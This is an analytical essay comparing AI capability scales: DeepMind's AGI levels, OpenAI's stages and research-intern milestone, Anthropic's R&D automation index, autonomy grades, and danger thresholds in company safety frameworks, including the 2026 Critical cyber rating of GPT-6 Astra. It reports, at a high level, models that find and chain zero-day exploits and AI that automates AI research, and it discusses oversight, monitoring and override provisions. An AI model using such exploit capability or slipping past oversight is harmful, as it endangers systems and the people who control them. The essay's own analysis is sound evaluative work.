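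Morris and colleagues also leave unsettled whether a system must pass metacognitive tasks to count as general. Their third principle makes metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, and the heading of the general column includes learning new skills, but they later ask whether passing such tasks should always be required. If it is, a model that knows an enormous amount but can't learn a new skill wouldn't belong in the general column at any level, however well it did on everything else, whereas otherwise it could be an Expert AGI.

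A system's rating also depends on the tools available to the people it is compared with. Their scores would differ a great deal depending on whether they used pen and paper, a search engine, or an AI assistant. Morris and colleagues think the right choice of tools may depend on the task. They would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none, because the driver with aids is the realistic alternative. That makes sense for deciding whether to allow the car on the road, but it means that a system that stays the same could fall to a lower percentile as people's tools improve.

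People still use the levels for planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. It focuses on Exceptional AGI, meaning a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Whether "a wide range" is 70% of tasks or 95% hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter for a law or contract that took effect when a system reached Level 4.

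### Who the system has to beat

The matrix compares Level 1 systems with an unskilled person and Level 2 to 4 systems with adults who have the relevant skill.

Moving up one level can take years of progress on one task but only a minor update on another. An untrained adult reading chest X-rays does little better than guessing. A system that outperforms 30% of radiologists is far better than that adult but still short of the 50th percentile, so it has to go on Level 1, described as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Level 1 on this task therefore includes everything from a guesser to a slightly below-average radiologist. By contrast, nearly every adult can recognise a friend's voice, so the gap between unskilled and skilled people is small, and a modest improvement could carry a system across all of Level 1.

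Level 2 is also harder to reach than its name, "Competent", suggests. A system has to match the typical translator at translation, the typical accountant at accounting, and so on across most cognitive tasks, which no single person can do. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI by the standard of the median human, who has never learned most of these skills, so a system could meet that definition and still be at Level 1 of the matrix.

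Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own definitions. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they define Expert as beating 90% of people who have the relevant skill, which here means people who can draw. Being better than most people only puts DALL-E 2 above the 50th percentile of the general public, which could be well below the 50th percentile of illustrators. The stated reason therefore doesn't support the rating, though the rating may be right.

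Self-driving cars get similar treatment. A car that can drive itself anywhere, Level 5 on the SAE scale, would likely be Level 5 in the matrix too. According to a footnote, Level 4 in the matrix might be arguable, but the public may not accept such cars until they are safer than every human driver. The fourth principle excludes considerations like public acceptance. SAE levels don't measure skill, so they can't determine a car's percentile either.

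AlphaFold's Level 5 rating rests on a comparison with the world's top scientists, but no scientist can work out a protein's folded shape unaided from a sequence of several hundred amino acids. Shah and colleagues use AlphaFold as their example of an AI system working in a domain that people "do not understand natively". If the comparison group consists of adults who have the skill, it is empty, so a percentile is meaningless.

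The comparison still fails if people are allowed to use tools. Structural biologists determine protein shapes with X-rays and electron microscopes, often over months, and researchers check AlphaFold's predictions against their results. AlphaFold's advantage over people with a laboratory is therefore that it is vastly faster and cheaper, while people without one can't do the task at all. Whether AlphaFold is "superhuman" depends on whether tools are allowed, which Morris and colleagues leave open. Neither answer gives a ranking like that of Stockfish, which is better at chess than all of the millions of people who play it.

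Morris and colleagues embrace this consequence at the top of the general column. They suggest that a superintelligence might have abilities that people lack entirely, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, and that such abilities would outperform all humans "by definition". But a program that translated whale calls correctly one time in twenty would also outperform every human, yet still be a bad translator. Where people can't do a task, a Level 5 rating shows only that the system can do it to some degree. Judging how well it does the task requires an absolute measure, such as its error rate.

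### A third column

The performance axis has six levels and the generality axis has two, narrow and general. Many systems don't fit clearly into either column. A medical model that answers exam questions, reads scans and drafts letters to patients does more than one clearly scoped job, but it doesn't cover a wide range of cognitive tasks. The narrow column allows for a "set of tasks", which is why Siri is classified as narrow, but the matrix doesn't specify how large a set must be to count as general.

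*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) proposes a "Broad" column between Narrow and General, for a "diverse and complex set of tasks across multiple domains". According to Lassiter and Bent, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later made a similar complaint and divided generality into five grades. Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on the Expert level of the new column, which they call Specialized Generalist Intelligence (SGI). They think developers should aim for SGI before trying to raise every ability at once, because a system that is excellent at something valuable is useful long before it is good at everything.

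They divide that cell into three stages:

| Stage | Specialist ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging SGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain | At least that of an unskilled human |
| Competent SGI | About 20% of typical tasks | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert SGI | 90th percentile on about 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults |

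In 2024, Zhang and colleagues regarded medical systems built on language models, such as Google's Med-Gemini, as close to the first stage. They take the figure of 20% from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects, and reason that mastering 20% of skills would let a system handle nearly 80% of everyday situations. They offer no measurements to support this, and the rule might easily fail here. If a job requires ten skills in sequence, a system with only eight of them can't finish it.

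The stages describe real differences between systems, but the new column doesn't lie between the old ones. A system at the first stage is an Emerging AGI that is also an expert in one domain, which the original matrix can record by placing it in two cells, as it did with ChatGPT. A system at the second stage matches the median skilled adult across a broad range of tasks, which makes it a Competent AGI. A system at the third stage is expert at about 90% of tasks, which is surely "most" of them, so it is an Expert AGI by the original rule. Zhang and colleagues have in effect added a way to report a system's best and typical abilities together.

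A column for breadth alone would have a different problem, because a system's breadth depends on the level of performance required. The 2023 language models were very broad at Level 1 and much narrower at Level 2. Even with more columns, one couldn't say how general a system is without specifying the level.

### Listing the mixture

Morris and colleagues recognized that a single cell doesn't show how a system's performance varies across tasks. They expected an Emerging AGI to reach Level 2, or perhaps Level 3, on some tasks. They therefore ask developers to describe the mixture of levels in a model's documentation, such as its model card, the summary of uses, test results and limitations that often accompanies a release. A developer might report that a model is at least Emerging on 95% of tasks, Competent on 60% and Expert on 20%, and then name the tasks in each group.

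The specific skills a system has matter more than the percentages on its card. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A system that gained them in the opposite order might have the same overall level and the same percentages. They also attach risks to whole levels, with mass job losses likely around Expert AGI and the most extreme dangers at Exceptional AGI and above, and they pair the levels with degrees of autonomy in a separate table. Those links are less reliable for a system with uneven abilities. A model could be at Level 1 overall but at Level 4 in breaking into computer networks, and a regulator who knew only its overall level would prepare for the wrong risks.

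Asking developers to report a mixture of levels on model cards is a good idea, but it depends on a benchmark that doesn't exist. Without an agreed set of tasks and measured groups of skilled adults, each developer would choose its own tasks and people, and two cards couldn't be compared. Burnell and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Morris and Legg, call the levels a first step and make a profile of ten abilities the main result. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school instead of with skilled adults.

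## OpenAI's five stages and other company roadmaps

OpenAI's capability ladder became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees five levels for tracking progress towards AGI. Each level describes a different kind of AI system.

| Level | Name | Reported definition | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI that can hold a conversation | An interface |
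| 2 | Reasoners | AI that solves problems at a human level | A skill |
| 3 | Agents | AI that can act for a user, for several days | A mode of use |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | An output |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | An economic role |

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) attributes most of these definitions to an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. The detail about several days comes from Quartz. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had presented the levels to its staff and, according to Quartz, that it was close to Level 2. The only evidence that it was so close came from an unnamed person, who told Bloomberg that leaders had shown employees a research project in which GPT-4 displayed human-like reasoning. OpenAI declined to comment further.

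OpenAI published no test or pass mark for any of the levels. Level 2 comes closest to having a human baseline. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) quotes a fuller definition, in which a Reasoner does "basic problem-solving tasks as well as a human with a doctorate-level education" who has no tools. The definition doesn't specify which problems to use or what field the doctorate is in.

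In the Level 3 definition, "several days" could mean elapsed time or the time a person would need for the same work. A program that checks a website every minute for a week runs for days but does very little. A fast agent might finish three days of human work in an hour. The definition also doesn't include a required success rate. Axios suspected that companies might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

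AGI isn't one of OpenAI's five stages. Goldman asked whether the company would claim it at Level 4, Level 5 or a later Level 6. She also suspected that the vagueness was useful to OpenAI, because a company close to Level 2 doesn't seem to be behind its rivals or alarmingly far ahead of them.

### Whether each stage implies the ones before

A system can meet the definition of a later stage without meeting those of the earlier ones. AlphaFold aids in invention (stage 4), since biologists use its predictions to design drugs, but it can't hold a conversation (stage 1). A system that ran a small taxi company would do the work of an organisation (stage 5) without inventing anything or solving problems that call for a doctorate (stage 2).

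Even if OpenAI had only general-purpose models in mind, which would exclude AlphaFold, its own reports from 2026 suggest that those models don't follow the order neatly either. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that "transformative capabilities" have emerged in mathematics. A model that helps mathematicians reach new results fits the description of an Innovator, which only has to "aid" in invention.

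Agents have done less well at working alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, which is at most one working day and well short of "several days".

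A model with both results would match the hypothetical system D from the first section, which could prove a new theorem but not complete a day of office work unaided. This is plausible because one correct proof among a hundred failed attempts is still a new theorem, whereas an agent on a long job has to get most steps right or detect its own mistakes.

The comparison is weak evidence, because the two reports may concern different models and a researcher who steps in may only be saving time on a task the agent would have finished anyway. But OpenAI does say that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks, so it isn't safe to infer that a system at Level 4 has also reached Level 3.

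### The stages as a product plan

The stages are easier to defend as a product plan than as a measurement. A company with a popular chatbot can improve its reasoning, let it operate a computer, and later sell it to laboratories or use it to run whole departments. Each stage gives customers something new, and people can check whether a product is on sale without calculating a percentile. Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders could change the levels in response to feedback from employees, investors and the board, which would be more usual for a plan than for a measuring scale.

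A plan also doesn't have to be cumulative. If models become useful for mathematics before they can work unaided for a day, the company can release its products in a different order. But on this reading, "we are close to Level 2" describes what OpenAI will offer next. It doesn't measure how far the company is from AGI, which OpenAI introduced the levels to track.

The company has since published other measures of progress. Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. This measure doesn't require drawing lines between stages, but Pachocki concedes that it wasn't clear beforehand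 which abilities would appear at which value. A customer or regulator therefore can't use perplexity alone to judge whether a model can do a particular job.

*Research acceleration* measures progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It doesn't use the five stages either. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said RSI seems to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

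### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI has two milestones for automating its own research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces both to October 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026 it announced it had reached this goal "according to our measurements".

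This definition is better than the one for Agents because it gives the length of the tasks in human working time and makes clear that people are in charge. It also allows for all those interventions, since an intern is supposed to need direction. But it still doesn't specify a success rate. A system that completes 30% of such tasks and one that completes 90% could both meet the definition, though they would be very different assistants.

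OpenAI also chose the measurements, collected them and judged the result. Many of its published figures measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spent all night on an unproductive experiment would also raise it. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

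The next milestone is vaguer. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is making strong progress towards the March 2028 target. It gives no task length this time. The main difference from the intern seems to be that people would supervise the system instead of directing it, but OpenAI doesn't explain how supervising differs from directing.

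### Anthropic's automation levels

The research institute Epoch AI distinguishes direction from supervision. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
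|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, much as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the results |
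| 5: Autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted these levels for its R&D Automation Index, one of the metrics introduced in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Its model Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

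Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at Level 3 or above, and none was at Level 5.

Reporting the share of work at or above a level is a sound way to use an ordinal scale, because renumbering the levels wouldn't change the result. But the share depends on how one divides the work into tasks. Suppose each task counts equally and AI leads three out of ten, or 30%. Splitting one of those three into five smaller tasks, all led by AI, raises the share to seven out of fourteen, or 50%, even though the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at different times. That is sensible, but another team could easily produce a different list of tasks.

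The choice of cutoff may also make the change in the work look more sudden than it was. Anthropic's figures imply that more than 64% of the work was at Level 3, just below the cutoff for the headline number. If people at Anthropic had become only slightly less inclined to direct each step, a lot of work could have crossed the cutoff at once. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain if little had changed.

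Like the driving levels, these levels rank how work is divided between people and AI, not how well it is done. A company could raise its index by supervising the same model less closely, or lower it by adding checks after an accident. The index therefore measures deployment more than capability. This suits Anthropic's purpose of showing outsiders how much of AI development is done by AI, but it makes companies hard to compare.

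The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers call their own "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Definitions of the top level differ too. Epoch AI allows "little or no human involvement" at Level 5, while Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a system that finds a problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involvement. A task that a person checks briefly could therefore qualify as Level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Mint's.

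METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at the company, which can differ a lot from the share of tasks AI leads. If AI took over 90% of the tasks but the rest still took just as long, those remaining tasks would limit the overall speedup. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions.

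### Alibaba's route to superintelligence

In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described three stages on the way to ASI. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, the first is "Emergence of Intelligence", in which AI learns from humans. The second is "Autonomous Action", in which AI assists humans by breaking down complex tasks and using tools. The third is "Self-Iteration", in which AI surpasses humans by learning directly from the physical world and improving its own training. Wu called the second "the stage we are in today". He gave no test for this, and his scheme didn't require anyone outside the company to confirm it.

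Wu's stages also combine three things that can vary independently: how an AI system learns, what it does for people, and whether it outperforms them. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed every human Go player by playing against itself, without studying human games or assisting anybody.

AGI's place in Alibaba's roadmap shifted within weeks. In September Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable", which suggests that it had yet to arrive. By November, Zhang (2025) reports, he was describing the three stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. If the two lists match stage for stage, then Alibaba moved AGI from the future to the present by renaming the stage it had already said the world was in.

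Alibaba had commercial reasons to describe such a path. Wu used the same speech to promote a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure. In its introduction to Afra's column on the speech, the newsletter ChinaTalk judged that the rise in Alibaba's share price was probably the main reason for the new rhetoric. Still, both ChinaTalk and Afra found Wu sincere, or at least convincing as a believer.

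### Milestones for forecasting

The AI Futures Project uses milestones to forecast AI progress, not to announce products. Its scenario *AI 2027* includes a "superhuman coder" and, later, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that could fully automate AI research and development. The group estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind this measure leave out much of real research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

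No company has to declare that it has reached one of these milestones, so outsiders argue about the date. In a commentary, thezvi puts the speed-up that METR found several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This compares only pace and doesn't show that any system is already a Superhuman AI Researcher.

A related scheme, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defines levels by how much AI systems multiply the labour going into AI research, so "3x AIs" triple it. Unlike level numbers, these factors allow comparisons such as "twice as much", but they depend on an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI. The scheme adds a separate level for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much.

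According to a later comment on the post, the Superhuman AI Researcher is probably below that level. To beat the experts at virtually everything, a system would have to fix all its weaknesses relative to people, including in vision, but it might automate AI research while still having some of them. A system with uneven abilities could therefore reach the milestone that matters most for the pace of AI progress without meeting a broad definition of AGI.

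### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether the company had reached AGI. In 2019, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, became its preferred partner for commercialising some "pre-AGI technologies". Under the rules Goldman described in 2024, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover such a system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board could make.

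OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more concrete standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over the years. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement that counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

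That earnings threshold is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success instead of capability. A narrow system that excelled at placing advertisements might meet it, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs could fall short if rivals offered the same thing cheaply. Morris and colleagues rule out this kind of test in their fourth principle, which ranks systems by their potential and not their deployment.

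In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so the final decision would no longer be OpenAI's. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to hosting developers' access to its models. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 even if AGI came first, but its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever was earlier. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would also continue until verification. The panel would have had to decide yes or no on whether AGI had been reached, a question on which researchers disagree by several levels of Google DeepMind's matrix.

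They will probably never have to. In the amended agreement of April 2026, the latest the companies have announced, OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the news site The Verge both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the expert panel or the research rights, so some minor term could still depend on AGI, but the licence and the payments now run to fixed dates.

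## Levels of autonomy and levels of danger

Autonomy levels rank systems by how far they act without human direction or approval, and danger levels rank them by how much severe harm they could cause or help someone cause. People often take a high level on either scale as a sign that a model is highly capable overall, but such a system can still be mediocre at most tasks.

### Six roles for an AI system

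Morris and colleagues published a separate table of six autonomy levels alongside their matrix of performance and generality. The levels describe how a person and an AI system share a task.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Performance likely to "unlock" it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
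| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals | Training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, while the person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing science, as in protein folding | Expert AGI |
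| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

"Expert" refers to a role in this table but to a performance percentile in the matrix. Grammarly, for example, performs at the Expert level, yet people use it as a Tool.

A system's performance "unlocks" a role when people could probably use the system successfully in that role, but they don't have to. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may want a car with no automation for driving lessons, licence tests or pleasure, or in weather that stops the sensors from working. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

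Companies can also give a weak system more autonomy than it can handle. Suppose a shop uses the best available language model to draft refund decisions, and a clerk reads and approves each one. Its competitor uses an old program that looks for a few keywords and pays refunds without anyone checking them. The competitor's system is far less capable but has more autonomy, and it will probably pay many refunds it shouldn't.

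The last column of the table generally sets a higher bar for narrow systems than for general ones. A narrow system must be Expert to be a likely Consultant, while a general one only has to be Emerging. Morris and colleagues point out that an Emerging AGI may perform above its overall level on the particular task a person needs. That is a sensible reason, but it implies that performance on the task matters more than overall level.

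The top level of the scale, Agent, also requires some capability. Morris and colleagues assume that an Agent can act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. The refund program can't do either, so it isn't an Agent on this scale even though nobody supervises it. Many products sold as "agents" also wouldn't qualify. OpenAI uses the word for systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", as Lassiter and Bent note, but a coding agent that often needs a person to step in is closer to a Collaborator.

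The protein-folding example looks misplaced if Morris and colleagues have AlphaFold in mind. AlphaFold returns a structure when a scientist submits a sequence, which is what a Consultant does. It is extremely good at this task, but that doesn't mean it leads the research.

### Four properties of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four properties that together make up an "agentic profile". They compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and graded each property from 0 to 5:

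- Autonomy has grades adapted from the driving levels.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly, through goals that the system has to break into many parts, to goals that it generates for itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which the system works effectively.

The generality scale has five grades above zero.

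| Grade | Range of tasks |
|---|---|
| G.0 | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks |

Any scale that measures only breadth depends on how well a system has to perform, and these grades don't specify that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, but a stricter or looser standard could change that grade.

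They rated four systems on all four properties:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four, but both language models are more general. The profiles don't determine whether the car or Claude is "more agentic" overall. AlphaGo plays Go far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is at or below Claude on every property because the profiles mostly leave out how well a system does its task.

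The efficacy grades have their own problem because each one combines two scales. The first is the system's impact, which can be observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The second is its environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people) or physical. For any system that can act, one step up on either scale adds one grade. A program with complete control of a simulated world therefore gets E.3, the same grade as a robot with a few limited movements in a real factory, though only the robot could break someone's arm. Adding the steps assumes they are equal in size, but an ordinal scale only ranks its levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as heuristics and accept that the weightings may need to change.

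The profiles describe deployed systems more than models. If a developer connects a chatbot to a browser and a company's payment system, the chatbot's efficacy rises even though the model is unchanged. This makes the profiles useful for deciding how much oversight a product needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for systems at A.1 and possibly continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, for those at A.4. A higher autonomy grade isn't necessarily an improvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless a system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want.

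### How a danger threshold works

Under their safety policies, AI companies use danger thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A company first names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability, judges whether they have crossed the threshold, and if so, applies the safeguards its policy requires.

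OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model could make existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model could open an unprecedented one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

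| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
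| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Some of these thresholds use baselines from fixed years. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and in self-improvement it compares research with that of 2024. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would be compared with the one before, and small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model seeming to provide much extra help.

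The two thresholds in a domain don't form a strictly cumulative scale. In biology, High is about helping novices, while the first route to Critical is about helping experts. A model that could design dangerous new pathogens, but explained its designs so badly that only a virologist could use them, would be Critical without meeting the definition of High. This matters little if the company applies the stricter safeguards anyway.

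### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the reduction to High and Critical as a way to tie each level to specific commitments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change. He accepts that Low and Medium may have had no practical function, since any decent model was at least Medium by then, but he found that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was, on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. The lower levels showed how a model was progressing before it reached a dangerous threshold, but the decimals are harder to defend because nobody had established that the levels were equally spaced.

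Anthropic initially assigned levels to whole models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Morris and colleagues describe how each level linked dangerous capabilities to measures for containing and deploying a model. The leading models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomous ability. A model's most dangerous capability therefore set its level, but the level alone did not indicate which capability that was.

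Anthropic's 2026 policy instead sets separate thresholds for named dangers. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. They roughly match OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in the same domain, though Critical also covers a model that could make a biological threat without human intervention.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each marks a point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets them separately for domains such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI research, and it added harmful manipulation in 2025. All its thresholds are "critical", whereas OpenAI uses that word only for the higher of its two, so reaching a "critical" level can mean different things at the two companies.

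### The 2026 ratings

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any domain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

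OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

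This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the rating still required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. No test score defines the threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had described High models as ones that could develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first part of that description already sounds close to what Astra did. High and Critical differ mostly in how many systems a model can break into and how little human help it needs, and OpenAI has published no number for either.

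The rating applies to Astra's capability, not to the product most people can use. OpenAI's published test results are for Astra with access to advanced cyber functions that only selected users receive.

The Critical threshold was more settled than the consequences of crossing it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also changing its rules at the time.

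Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. This rating is easier to interpret than a single danger level would be. It means Anthropic thinks the model could give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, and it doesn't cover hacking.

### Why uneven systems are easier to place

Danger thresholds suit systems with uneven abilities because companies judge each domain separately. Suppose two models have danger scores out of 100 in cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement, and a score of 90 crosses the threshold in any domain. The first model scores 95, 20 and 20, an average of 45. The second scores 50 in all three. An average would rank the second model as more dangerous, but only the first has an ability that calls for new safeguards. Separate thresholds identify both the model and the domain that need safeguards.

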